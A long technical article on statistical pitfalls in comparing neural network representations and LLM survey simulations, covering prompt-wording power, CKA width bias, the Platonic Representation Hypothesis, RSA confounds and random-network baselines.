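Some companies now ask language models to play consumers because this is cheaper than surveying people. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) studied how to test the results. They gave ten models up to 100 invented personas, each with an age, occupation and income, and asked each persona whether it would be interested in buying sneakers or boots. They worded each question in many ways, and the models answered each wording several times.

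The usual tests treat the personas as independent, but all the personas respond to the same wordings, so one unusually persuasive wording can sway many of them at once. Helm and Priebe checked the tests by comparing sneakers with sneakers, using two different sets of wordings. In samples of 50 personas, one standard test falsely found a significant preference 31 to 72 percent of the time in the nine models whose answers varied. Helm and Priebe therefore average over personas and repeats and run a sign-flip test across wordings. That test gave false positives in 2 to 8 percent of samples.

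They then compared sneakers with boots and recorded how often the test found a difference. These are the results for 50 personas in three of the models.

| Model | 5 wordings, 5 repeats | 5 wordings, 20 repeats | 20 wordings, 5 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8B | 16% | 16% | 67% |
| Mistral 14B | 49% | 49% | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B | 28% | 29% | 90% |

Quadrupling the repeats made practically no difference, while quadrupling the wordings greatly increased power at the same cost in model calls. Helm and Priebe advise researchers to spend their budget on new wordings before repeats. In their simulations, wordings were also a better use of the budget than personas. (The advice can't help if a model has almost no preference to detect. Qwen3 4B nearly always answered yes, and its power was 3 percent or less in all three designs.)

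The design effect explains most of this pattern, but the permutation floor should also contribute. With five wordings the two-sided floor is 0.0625, so the test as Helm and Priebe describe it should never be significant at 5 percent, yet the table shows significant results. A p-value estimated from a limited number of random flips can fall below its true value by chance, but that could hardly explain the highest rate they report with five wordings, 67 percent in Qwen3 14B. Their program may differ from the published algorithm. The five-wording results are therefore uncertain, and the true advantage of 20 wordings could be even larger.

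Helm and Priebe also state a theorem that the test's power approaches 1 as the number of personas grows, for any fixed number of wordings. At the 5 percent level, this is false for fewer than six wordings. With a single wording, flipping the sign doesn't change the size of the difference, so the two-sided p-value is always 1, however many personas there are.

Whether new wordings are always the better choice depends on what they cost. Suppose a new item costs c_item to create and each measurement of it costs c_repeat. For a fixed budget, the number of measurements per item that minimizes the variance is

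m = √((c_item/c_repeat) × (1 − r)/r).

A language model can write new wordings for almost nothing, so the formula gives less than 1 and each wording needs only one answer. If a vignette by a clinical psychologist costs 100 times as much as one measurement and r is 0.45, the best design takes about 11 measurements per vignette. Expensive items like these are therefore worth measuring several times, but nowhere near 1,000 times.

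Each new wording adds one to the effective sample size only if it is independent of the others. One language model wrote all 50 sneaker wordings, and several differ only in saying "trainers" instead of "sneakers". If the 50 fell into ten groups of five near-duplicates, with a correlation of 0.8 within each group, the effective sample size would be about 12.

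## Comparing networks of different sizes: inputs against width

Using wider networks can raise their similarity score even when the number of inputs stays the same. Many researchers compare networks using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means that two networks arrange the same inputs in the same way. With few inputs and many units, unrelated networks can score close to 1, and wider ones score higher. If a study finds that larger models are more alike, the higher scores may therefore be due only to the models' size.

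### How linear CKA works

Most studies use the linear version of CKA. It starts from the activations of two networks for the same n inputs:

1. For each unit, subtract its average over the inputs.
2. For each pair of inputs, multiply their activations unit by unit and add up the products. The sum is positive if the two inputs push the units in the same direction and negative if they push them in opposite directions. Doing this for every pair, and for each input with itself, gives an n × n table K.
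3. Compute the same kind of table, L, for the other network, which may have a different number of units.
4. Multiply the two tables entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the overall size of the tables:

CKA = Σ K(i,j)L(i,j) / √(Σ K(i,j)² × Σ L(i,j)²).

The sums include the diagonal. In the four-item network of cat, dog, hammer and saw, the centered activations are −2 and −1.5 for cat and 2 and 1.5 for saw, so the cat–saw entry in K is −6.25. Every diagonal entry is +6.25. Suppose a second network has a single unit that responds to only two of the items. There are three ways to divide the items into two pairs.

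| The second network separates | CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|
| cat and dog from hammer and saw | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| cat and hammer from dog and saw | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| cat and saw from dog and hammer | 0 | −0.90 |
| (Average) | 0.45 | 0 |

Relabeling the second network's items at random produces each row equally often, so the average across rows is the score expected by chance, which is 0.45 for ordinary CKA. The diagonal entries are positive in both tables whatever the labels, and they raise the score. Including the diagonal had the same effect in the RSA example, where it changed a correlation of −0.30 to +0.35. Debiased CKA corrects for this, and its average is 0.

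### Why wider networks score higher

For any two tables, the average CKA over all relabelings is exactly

√(D₁D₂)/(n − 1),

where D₁ and D₂ are the participation ratios of the two networks. This is the soft count of dimensions used earlier for the reasoning concepts, measured on the same n inputs. If a network's activations vary equally and independently in p directions, the measured count is about np/(n + p). Two unrelated networks of this kind have an expected CKA of about p/(n + p).

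| Width | 100 inputs | 1,024 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.29 |

Random vectors with thousands of units are nearly perpendicular. Each table of their pairwise similarities has large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so any two such tables look alike.

Real activations vary in far fewer directions than there are units, so the bias is usually smaller than in the table. If both networks had a true dimension of 50, the chance score would be about 0.05 with 1,024 inputs, but about 0.77 with only the 18 concepts in TriForm. With so few items, CKA is hard to interpret even if the networks use only a small part of their width.

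The bias also inflates real similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove that if two networks share a signal and the number of inputs is fixed, CKA approaches 1 as the networks get wider, however weak the signal is. In their model, a true CKA of t gives an expected score of about

t + (1 − t) × p/(n + p).

With 1,024 inputs and a true value of 0.25, the score would be 0.57 at a width of 768 and 0.85 at 4,096.

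### Removing the bias

The debiased estimator starts by setting the diagonals of K and L to zero. Let K° and L° be the resulting tables, and let r(i) and s(i) be the sums of their rows. Then compute

H(K,L) = [Σ K°(i,j)L°(i,j) + Σr(i) × Σs(i)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 × Σ r(i)s(i)/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)).

Debiased CKA is H(K,L)/√(H(K,K) × H(L,L)). The two added terms remove the general average and the item effects (m and u(i) in the first section's model), leaving the correlation between the pair effects. The variance formula for item relabelings therefore applies with a = b = 0. For any two networks, the shuffled scores average 0 and have a standard deviation of √(2/(n(n − 3))), which is 0.014 with 100 inputs and 0.0014 with 1,024. The score is still noisy with few inputs, but greater width no longer raises it.

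Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested ordinary and debiased CKA on random numbers. They compared a table of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units with tables of 1,024 inputs and 10 to 250,000 units. Ordinary CKA rose steeply with width, while debiased CKA stayed near zero. An approximation they quote, which allows for unequal widths, predicts that ordinary CKA will rise from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range.

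Murphy and colleagues then compared two image-recognition networks with recordings of people looking at pictures. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings for 720 pictures and magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings, which measure the magnetic fields of brain activity, for 1,854. Ordinary CKA with the brain data rose from the early layers of the networks to the later ones, but it also rose after they shuffled the brain responses so that they no longer matched the pictures. Without this control, a researcher might have concluded that later layers resemble the brain more closely. Debiased CKA was about zero for the shuffled data. With the correct order, it was slightly positive for fMRI but still about zero for MEG.

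Brain recordings capture only some of the neurons, which can introduce another bias. Chun and colleagues published a correction for this in 2025, in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*. When Gröger and colleagues tried one of its estimators on simulated networks with a shared signal, the estimate stayed near its maximum at every width, far above debiased CKA. But that estimator corrects for dependence between units, and the simulated units were independent, so the result may not carry over to real recordings. Sampling of units should matter less for language models, because researchers can record every unit in a layer.

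Not every measure has the width bias. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, RSA scores for unrelated networks stayed near zero at all widths. RSA correlates the distances after subtracting their average and leaves out the diagonal.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks become more capable, they converge toward a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. They tested this by giving 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to image networks and the captions to language models. To compare two networks, they used mutual k-nearest neighbors (mKNN), listing each item's 10 nearest neighbors in each network and averaging the share that appear on both lists. More capable language models matched the image networks better. Global measures such as CKA,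 which use all pairs of items, showed the same trend.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with 12 language models and 17 image networks, or 204 pairs. The widest language models have 8,192 units. If activations varied equally in all directions, an image network with 1,024 units would have a chance CKA of 0.50 with a language model of the same width and 0.67 with one with 8,192 units. Studies also usually report the best match between any two layers, which favors larger models because they have more layers.

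Their correction handles both problems. It repeats the search over layers within each of several hundred shuffles of the captions, like the correction for choosing the best layer of a single model. Let T be the highest score in the real data, and c the 95th percentile of the highest scores from the real data and the shuffles. The calibrated score is

(T − c)/(1 − c),

or 0 if this is negative. Dividing by 1 − c is necessary because width inflates low similarities more than high ones. If c were exactly p/(n + p), the calibration would turn the inflated score in the formula above back into the true value t.

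Gröger and colleagues then correlated the similarity scores with the language models' ability.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (match after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, 10 neighbors | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, 100 neighbors | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Calibration barely changes the trend in the neighbor measure, because that measure's chance level is only k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 with 10 neighbors and 1,024 inputs, and does not depend on width. The trends in the global measures become much weaker. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbors, but not on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of Huh and colleagues' hypothesis rather than a refutation.

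Similarity also remains significant in the global measures for all 204 pairs, most of them with a p-value of about 0.002, the smallest that 500 shuffles can give. However, the increase in similarity with ability mostly disappears.

A remaining correlation of 0.45 is not zero, however. With 12 independent language models it would have a p-value of about 0.14, so it could be chance or a weaker form of convergence. The 204 pairs do not settle this, because they reuse the same 12 language models, which come from only three families and are therefore a clustered sample. (It is still a larger sample than the five models behind Yuan and Su's claim about scale.)

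The drop for debiased CKA is harder to explain. With 1,024 inputs, its shuffled scores have a standard deviation of 0.0014 for each pair of layers, so even the highest of several hundred shuffled scores should normally be within a few hundredths of zero. Subtracting so little could remove the trend only if the original scores had grown by little more than that across models.

Gröger and colleagues also tested whether networks agree on how close neighbors are. They used a version of CKA with a kernel that turns distances into similarities and ignores all but the closest inputs. With the narrowest kernel, the raw scores were near 1 but mostly no better than those from shuffled captions, which they interpret as disagreement about local distances. But a kernel that narrow leaves almost no similarity between different inputs, as the raw scores near 1 suggest, so the test may have had little information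 for detecting agreement.

### Global structure without exact distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changed two things at once. mKNN is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. Either difference could explain why the trend disappears with CKA.

They therefore built a global measure that ignores exact distances. It uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. The tree for 1,024 items has 1,023 links. The score is the share of links that appear in both networks' trees. This score also generally rose with model size on the same 204 pairs with the same calibration, and its rank correlation with mKNN across the pairs was 0.968.

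You and colleagues conclude that networks converge globally too, as long as the measure compares which items are linked and not how far apart they are. But at least half of the tree consists of links between nearest neighbors, because it always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbor, and 1,024 items have at least 512 different links of this kind. We should therefore expect a high correlation with mKNN. A test using only the longer links, which join separate groups of items, would be better evidence of global agreement.

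They also added distances to both measures. Each shared link received a weight of

exp(−|ln(d₁/d₂)|/τ),

where d₁ and d₂ are its lengths in the two networks, after rescaling each network's distances, and a smaller τ makes the comparison stricter. At τ = 1, mKNN kept 85.6 percent of its unweighted score and the tree measure kept 83.0 percent. These losses correspond to lengths that differ by roughly 17 to 20 percent. That may sound like close agreement, but in a wide network most distances are similar anyway, so unrelated links might agree almost as well.

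At τ = 0.01, less than 6 percent of either score remained. This setting is very strict, because a 1 percent difference in length reduces a link's weight to 0.37. You et al. point out that the scores must fall somewhat as τ shrinks, and they rely more on the trend with model size, which also flattened in both measures. They found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and language models.

In both studies, the growth in similarity is clearest in which items are neighbors and weaker in exact distances. Their results differ on whether the growth extends beyond neighborhoods, and the spanning tree does not settle that. Both studies used the same 1,024 Wikipedia items and 204 pairs of models, so their agreement is not an independent replication. A claim about what happens as language models improve is limited more by the sample of 12 language models than by the 1,024 inputs.

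### Distinct nouns and intrinsic dimension

The number of inputs can be misleading if many of them contain the same word. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) studies how sharing a word affects the inputs' intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a set of points varies locally.

Their main method estimates the dimension from the distances to each point's neighbors. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows roughly as r^d. The distance therefore has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/d) to include twice as many neighbors, which is 1.41 in two dimensions but only 1.07 in ten. The method compares the distance to neighbor number k with the distance to neighbor number k/2, and finds the d that best fits the ratios.

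Osman and colleagues collected 10,000 Wikipedia passages, each ending in a noun, and recorded a language model's activations at that noun. They varied the number of distinct nouns from 1 to 10,000 while keeping the number of passages fixed. With 25 nouns, each noun appeared in 400 different passages.

Activations for the same noun tend to cluster together. If each noun has more than k passages, a point's nearest k neighbors can all come from the same noun, and the estimate describes how that noun varies with context. If it has fewer, some neighbors must come from other nouns, and the estimate begins to describe how nouns differ from one another. The change should therefore begin at

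number of nouns = 10,000/k.

If 10,000 passages are split evenly among 78 nouns, each noun has about 128 passages, which matches k = 128. In a set of 50 nouns with 200 passages each, all 128 neighbors of a passage can share its noun. In a set of 250 nouns with 40 passages each, even the nearest 64 neighbors must include passages for other nouns.

The transition in the estimates occurred where the formula predicted in all eight models tested, including four from the Pythia family with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Sets with more nouns had a lower estimated dimension below the transition and a higher one above it. The transition did not move with model size, because its position depends only on how many passages there are, how many nouns they share and how many neighbors the method uses.

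Unequal numbers of distinct words can reverse a comparison between parts of speech. In ordinary text, nouns had a higher estimated dimension than prepositions in nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B, but the sample contained more than 2,600 nouns and about 43 prepositions. With 128 neighbors, the noun estimate mostly reflected differences between nouns, while the preposition estimate largely reflected differences between uses of the same preposition. When Osman and colleagues chose 25 words of each kind, with 400 passages per word, the prepositions had the higher dimension.

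The clustering was weaker in the last layers. In the sets with the most nouns, the share of neighbors with the same noun fell from nearly 1 to between 0.2 and 0.4, although the transition still occurred where predicted.

Osman and colleagues repeated each measurement on four sets of passages, and the results were so similar that the error bars are often too small to see. But all four sets used the same nouns, so the error bars do not include variation from the choice of nouns. The position of the transition depends less on that choice because it follows from counting, and it was the same with a mixture of nouns, verbs and other words.

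### Testing a measure on simulated data

Some measures remain reliable with few items. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied only 78 words that can be a noun or a verb, such as "walk", and used only 49 nouns to compare subjects with objects of a sentence. Before relying on their measure, they tested it on artificial data for which they knew the right answer.

They average a word's activations over its uses in each class, and divide the average for word i in class c into four parts:

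M(i,c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i,c).

Here μ is the overall average, α(i) is the effect of the word, β(c) is the effect of the class, and γ(i,c) is the effect specific to that word in that class, such as "walk" as a verb. The question is how much of the representation γ accounts for.

Squaring an estimate of γ would give a positive size even if there were no such effect, because the estimate contains noise from the sentences. Houghton and colleagues therefore divide the sentences in half, estimate γ in each half, and multiply the estimates, which removes the bias as cross-validated distances do for brain recordings. They repeat this with 200 random divisions and count an effect as present if the resulting interval excludes zero.

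The spread across divisions of the same sentences may not give a valid interval, which is why the simulations matter. Houghton and colleagues ran 252,000 simulations using artificial representations with known values of all four parts. They varied the number of words from 27 to 180, the width from 8 to 2,048 units, and the number of sentences per word and class from 10 to 100.

When an effect was absent, false positives occurred in 3.6 to 6.5 percent of runs, depending on the effect and the number of sentences, compared with an intended rate of 5 percent. The worst case was the class effect in networks eight units wide, at 14 percent. At the widths of the real language models, 768 to 2,048, the rates for the three effects were between 0 and 8 percent. In these wider representations, a γ with a true share of 10 percent had a median estimate of 10.1 percent with 24 sentences per word and class.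 The estimate stayed close to 10 percent even when sentences varied 50 times as much as words and classes.

When Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial language with no word-specific class effects, the widest networks with a nonlinear activation function surprisingly still showed a γ effect in 45 percent of runs. The measure rarely gave false positives in the simulations, so the effect probably arose in the networks themselves.

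In six language models with roughly 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters, γ was almost absent at the input. By the last layer, it accounted for 10 to 24 percent of the differences between the noun and verb averages, and 5 to 9 percent of the differences between the subject and object averages.

Width also affects another of their measures, the overlap between the directions for words and those for classes, but its effect is the opposite of its effect on CKA. The overlap expected by chance between unrelated directions was 0.25 in simulated networks with 8 units and 0.0015 in those with 2,048. A narrow network can therefore appear to mix the two kinds of information more than a wide one just because it has fewer units. Houghton and colleagues compare each overlap with its own chance level. In the language models, the overlap was below 0.01, but still 4 to 13 times the chance level.

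The low false positive rate applies to claims about the words in the study. The intervals come from repeatedly dividing the sentences while keeping all 78 words, so they do not show how much γ would vary with other words. Each word also had to occur at least ten times as a noun and ten times as a verb. This favors common words that are often used as both, so the result may not extend to rarer words.

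## Significant matches without the claimed meaning

A network with random weights can pass an item-level test. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* compares how image networks and language models arrange 1,561 words, names and made-up words. The image networks saw each word printed on the same 96 photographs, and the language models read it as text. In every comparison, the true pairing of items gave a better match than all 1,000 shuffled pairings. One of the image networks was untrained, so it could not have learned what any word means.

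### What the shuffled labels rule out

A significant result means that some property of a word affects its position in both networks, but it does not identify the property. In the untrained network, it can only be the word's appearance. Random weights scramble a picture, but similar pictures still produce similar activations, so "torch" tends to land near "touch". The language models are not given the shapes of the letters, but they also retain some information about spelling. In the paper, a partner that differed from a word by one letter was among that word's ten nearest neighbors 21 to 26 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent by chance. Agreement about spelling can therefore make the true pairing score higher than every shuffled one, because a shuffle that puts "torch" in the place of "bread" destroys that agreement.

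More words would make such a match more significant without changing its cause. With 100 items, debiased CKA has to reach about 0.024 to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. With 1,561 items, 0.0015 is enough, so even a faint resemblance in spelling would pass. (The paper used ordinary CKA and a neighbor measure, but these also become more sensitive with more items.)

The paper shuffled only among words of equal length, so length cannot explain the match, though the paper acknowledges that other features of a word's form could. An analyst could also shuffle only among words with similar spelling, but each restriction leaves fewer rearrangements, until every word is alone in its group and none can be shuffled.

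The paper therefore also uses the untrained network as a baseline. One of its measures is the share of a noun's ten nearest neighbors that belong to the same category, based on 384 nouns in six categories, such as animals and foods. Chance is 16.4 percent. The table compares the untrained network with four DINOv3 networks, which learned from images without captions or labels.

| Image network | Neighbors in the same category | p-value from shuffled categories | Standard errors above the untrained network |
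|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.3% | 0.039 | – |
| DINOv3-B | 19.4% | 0.001 | 0.7 |
| DINOv3-L | 22.3% | 0.0005 | 2.2 |
| DINOv3-H | 26.9% | 0.0005 | 4.2 |
| DINOv3-7B | 30.8% | 0.0005 | 5.5 |

DINOv3-B does hardly better than a network that has learned nothing, although its shuffle test result alone would count as strong evidence that an image network groups words by meaning. The two largest networks do clearly better. The standard errors treat the networks as independent, but all of them were given the same nouns, so a paired comparison might detect smaller differences.

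A trained network can beat an untrained one without representing meaning, because training can also improve how a network represents letters. The untrained network found the one-letter partner for 33 percent of words, DINOv3-B for 65 percent and DINOv3-L for 82 percent. MAE-H, another trained network, showed no sign of grouping words by meaning, but its CKA with SigLIP2-B, which learned from captioned images, was 0.54, higher than DINOv3-7B's 0.48. The baseline is also a single network, so it cannot show how much the scores of untrained networks vary, and it is smaller than the largest DINOv3 models.

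The clearest evidence of meaning comes from the names of 60 countries and their capitals. The words "Germany" and "Berlin" look nothing alike, and on average these pairs share hardly more letters than random words of the same lengths. In both DINOv3-H and DINOv3-7B, the capital was among the ten nearest neighbors for 36 of the 60 countries, compared with one in the untrained network. These pairs are better evidence than the comparison of all 1,561 words because appearance predicts so little about them. They do not show how the networks learned the connection, which may have come from text in the training images.

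### Different systems with matching distances

The image networks shared an accidental confound, spelling. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) created a confound deliberately. They trained one network to classify photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories, such as dogs and ships. They then trained a second network of the same design on the same photographs with one pixel changed in each. The changed pixel was in the same position in every photograph in a category, so its position revealed the category.

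The second network learned to use only the pixel. It classified photographs perfectly when they contained the pixel and was near chance (10 percent) when they did not. The first network performed equally well with or without the pixel.

Dujmović and colleagues chose the ten pixel positions using the first network's RDM, so that categories the network represented similarly had pixels close together. The RSA score between the two networks on photographs with these pixels was almost as high as the score between two normally trained networks. It was much lower when the positions were unrelated to the first network's distances or when the photographs had no added pixels. More photographs would not have exposed the difference, since each would have had its category's pixel in the same place.

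Two RDMs can match because of which items were chosen, and adding more items of the same kinds does not fix this. Suppose one network distinguishes only animals from tools, and another only grass from workbenches. If 20 photographs show animals on grass and 20 show tools on workbenches, the two RDMs are identical. An item-level test of the match has a p-value of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ if it uses every relabeling. With only two photographs of each kind, the p-value would be 0.33, so the extra photographs make it seem much safer to conclude, wrongly, that the networks distinguish the same things. If the 40 photographs instead include ten of each combination of object and background, the correlation between the RDMs falls from 1 to −0.03.

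Comparing models with one another, as Schütt and colleagues recommend, does not solve this problem. Dujmović and colleagues also used recordings from the macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognizing objects. A network that relied entirely on a small patch added to each picture matched the recordings as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs.

Real photographs are not arranged to imitate an RDM, so Dujmović and colleagues ran a further experiment in which they placed the pixels without using one. They took pictures from Kriegeskorte and colleagues' comparison of monkeys and people, and put the pixels for animate things near each other and those for inanimate things elsewhere, with smaller groups inside. The resulting network matched human brain recordings as well as a normally trained one did, while random pixel positions gave a significantly worse match. Colors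 and textures in real photographs may well follow the same hierarchy, since dogs look more like cats than like ships in many ways.

This makes such errors plausible, but the paper overstates the case by calling them "probable". Showing that a confound explains a published match would require finding that confound in the original pictures, which the paper acknowledges is difficult.

Defenders of RSA argue that it leaves out details for good reason. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen point out that the geometry does not depend on how information is distributed over individual neurons. A later brain area may depend only on which stimuli can be distinguished, and the geometry describes that. Some philosophers and psychologists go further and hold that a representation consists of its similarities to other representations. On that view, two systems with the same geometry represent the stimuli in the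 same way by definition.

Dujmović and colleagues accept that ignoring the distribution over neurons can be useful, but object that RSA also ignores which features of the stimuli produced the distances. The match between two systems can disappear when the pictures change, so the objection applies even if a representation is defined by its similarities. They still recommend RSA for comparing data with an RDM built from a stated hypothesis, such as differences in brightness. This makes the rival explanations explicit, but the researcher still needs pictures for which those explanations predict different distances.

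### Equivalent networks with different similarities

A poor match can also mislead. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that networks that are equally good at the same tasks can have different similarity matrices when the stimuli have a symmetry, as directions on a compass do.

The simplest example has four neurons whose preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. A neuron's activity is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. The similarity of two stimuli is the product of each neuron's activities for the two stimuli, summed over the four neurons.

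| Preferred directions | Activities for north | Activities for east | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| north, east, south, west | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| northeast, southeast, southwest, northwest | 0.71, 0, 0, 0.71 | 0.71, 0.71, 0, 0 | 0.5 |

The second network is the first one rotated by 45 degrees. A later layer can recover any direction perfectly from either network, so the difference in similarity does not affect a task that treats all directions alike. It would matter for a task in which north had a special role.

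More stimuli reduce the discrepancy but do not remove it. The RSA correlation between the two networks, using 1 minus the cosine similarity as the distance, is 0.66 with eight evenly spaced directions and approaches 0.90 as the number of directions grows.

More neurons help more here, unlike in most of the earlier examples. With n neurons, where n is a multiple of 4, turning the network can change the normalized similarity of two stimuli by at most

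(2/n) × tan(π/n),

as long as each neuron still responds to half the circle. This is 0.5 for four neurons, 0.10 for eight and 0.02 for sixteen. But a larger network may not use its extra neurons in this way. In one simulation, training lined up 15 neurons along just four directions, and the similarities continued to drift as training went on.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found the same effect in 1,000 small networks trained to reconstruct rotated versions of one handwritten character. The CKA between two networks fell as the angle between their arrangements of neurons grew (correlation −0.91), but the accuracy of the reconstructions was not clearly related to the angle. A researcher may want to know how a network divides the work among its neurons, so they do not regard the difference in similarity as an error in itself. The error is to conclude from it that the networks do different things.

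### Randomized networks as the null hypothesis

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should routinely test explanations of neural networks against networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number of tests. The paper lists many methods that likewise find plausible explanations in networks that have learned nothing.

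Its proposed test has the same form as a permutation test:

1. Analyze the trained network and record how well the explanation fits.
2. Give the network new random weights, keep its architecture, and repeat the whole analysis.
3. Repeat step 2 many times and compute the p-value as usual, with the random networks in place of the shuffles.

Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, since 1/21 is 0.048.

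The paper applied the test with 100 random networks to BERT, an early language model. A simple classifier used BERT's activations to predict whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. With 1,000 sentences, it did much better than guessing at every layer, but it did not do significantly better than with the random networks at any layer. A classifier for parts of speech did better with BERT than with the random networks only in the middle layers.

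The paper's third experiment combined random layers with the trained embedding table, which supplies a fixed vector for each token before the first layer. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, these vectors alone accounted for about 45 percent of the variance in the latitude and longitude of named places. Passing them through the random layers reduced this to about 38 percent by the last layer, and the trained layers ended clearly above that. This comparison isolates what the trained layers add; measuring the effect of training as a whole would require randomizing the embedding table too.

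A trained network can contain information even if a classifier reads it no better from that network than from random ones. The paper makes this point about parts of speech, which are often easy to identify from the words themselves and can still be read after the words pass through random layers. Guessing is the right baseline for testing whether a classifier can read the information, but a claim that the trained network computes it should be tested against random networks.

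*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the improved methods researchers might want instead of more statistics already amount to statistical controls, such as limits on a classifier's complexity. It also argues that testing whether an explanation is useful in practice requires a baseline. It exempts exploratory work, which produces hypotheses rather than testing them.

A more serious limitation is that a random network is easy to beat, and the paper itself calls this "a low bar". Its example is a network with two internal units, A and B, that both copy the input, and an output that is on if either unit is on. An explanation that includes only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that includes only B. Testing more inputs cannot decide between them, but switching A on while the input is off can, because the output then comes on, which the explanation with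 only B does not predict.

The p-value from this test also doesn't show whether the result would hold for new sentences. All 100 random versions of BERT process the same sentences as the trained one, so the test accounts for the randomness of the weights but not for the choice of sentences.

### Counting the words

Sometimes a baseline needs no neural network. To test whether the Gemma models arrange emotions alike, Hollowell fitted a rotation and one overall change of scale from one model's emotion vectors to another's. He fitted this map on four fifths of the 171 emotions and used it to predict the positions of the rest. When he mapped the smallest base model to the largest, the predicted position of every held-out emotion was closest to that emotion's actual vector in the largest model. None of 10,000 shuffles did as well, which gives p = 0.0001.

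For the control, Hollowell split the 100 story topics in half and represented each emotion only by how often different words occurred in its stories. Matching these word counts between the halves correctly identified 150 of the 171 emotions (87.7 percent) in one direction and 151 (88.3 percent) in the other. Guessing would identify about one. Removing the emotion names from the counts made no difference.

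These figures are close to the 88 to 92 percent that the models' own vectors achieved when the two halves covered different topics. They are not directly comparable with the perfect score, for which both models were given the same stories. Hollowell concludes that vocabulary alone is enough to do well at this task. The models may represent more than vocabulary, but the retrieval score is poor evidence that they do.

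The embedding tables provide similar evidence. Hollowell averaged the fixed vectors of the words in each emotion's stories, without running any layer of the models, and refitted the rotations. In all 30 combinations of source and target model, each held-out emotion's rotated vector was closest to the same emotion's vector in the target model.

The layers may contribute more to the correlations with human ratings. Vectors from the embedding tables correlated with valence ratings at 0.48 to 0.51, compared with 0.71 to 0.78 for vectors from the models' later layers. For arousal, the correlations were 0.12 to 0.18 for the embedding tables and 0.36 to 0.67 for the later layers. The increase over the embedding table is better evidence of what the layers do than the full correlation is.

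Adding more emotions would not remove the problem with vocabulary, because stories about each new emotion would have their own typical words. Stories that convey an emotion without those words, as Keeman's vignettes do, would be a better test.

### Which faults more items can repair

Each of these studies had more than enough items or relabelings to produce a low p-value. The table separates faults that more items of the same kind can fix from those that need a different fix.

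| Fault | Would more items of the same kind help? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest possible p-value is too high | Yes | A more specific hypothesis, fixed in advance |
| The result depends on which items the researcher chose | Yes, if they are independent and represent the wider set | – |
| Items that match in meaning also match in spelling, background or vocabulary | No, the false explanation becomes more significant | Items that separate the two, or shuffles within matched groups |
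| The input or architecture already produces the match | No | Untrained networks, embedding tables or word counts |
| Equivalent networks have different similarities | Partly | Comparing what the networks can do |
| Several explanations fit every input | No | Changing the activations and checking the output |

Controlling for a confound can also increase the number of items a study needs. Suppose a researcher has eight photographs, each showing an animal or a tool on either grass or a workbench, with two photographs of each combination. Shuffling the animal and tool labels freely allows 35 divisions, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.029. Shuffling them separately within each background prevents the background from explaining the result, but leaves only 18 divisions. The smallest possible p-value rises to 0.056, so the study can no longer reach significance at the 5 percent level.
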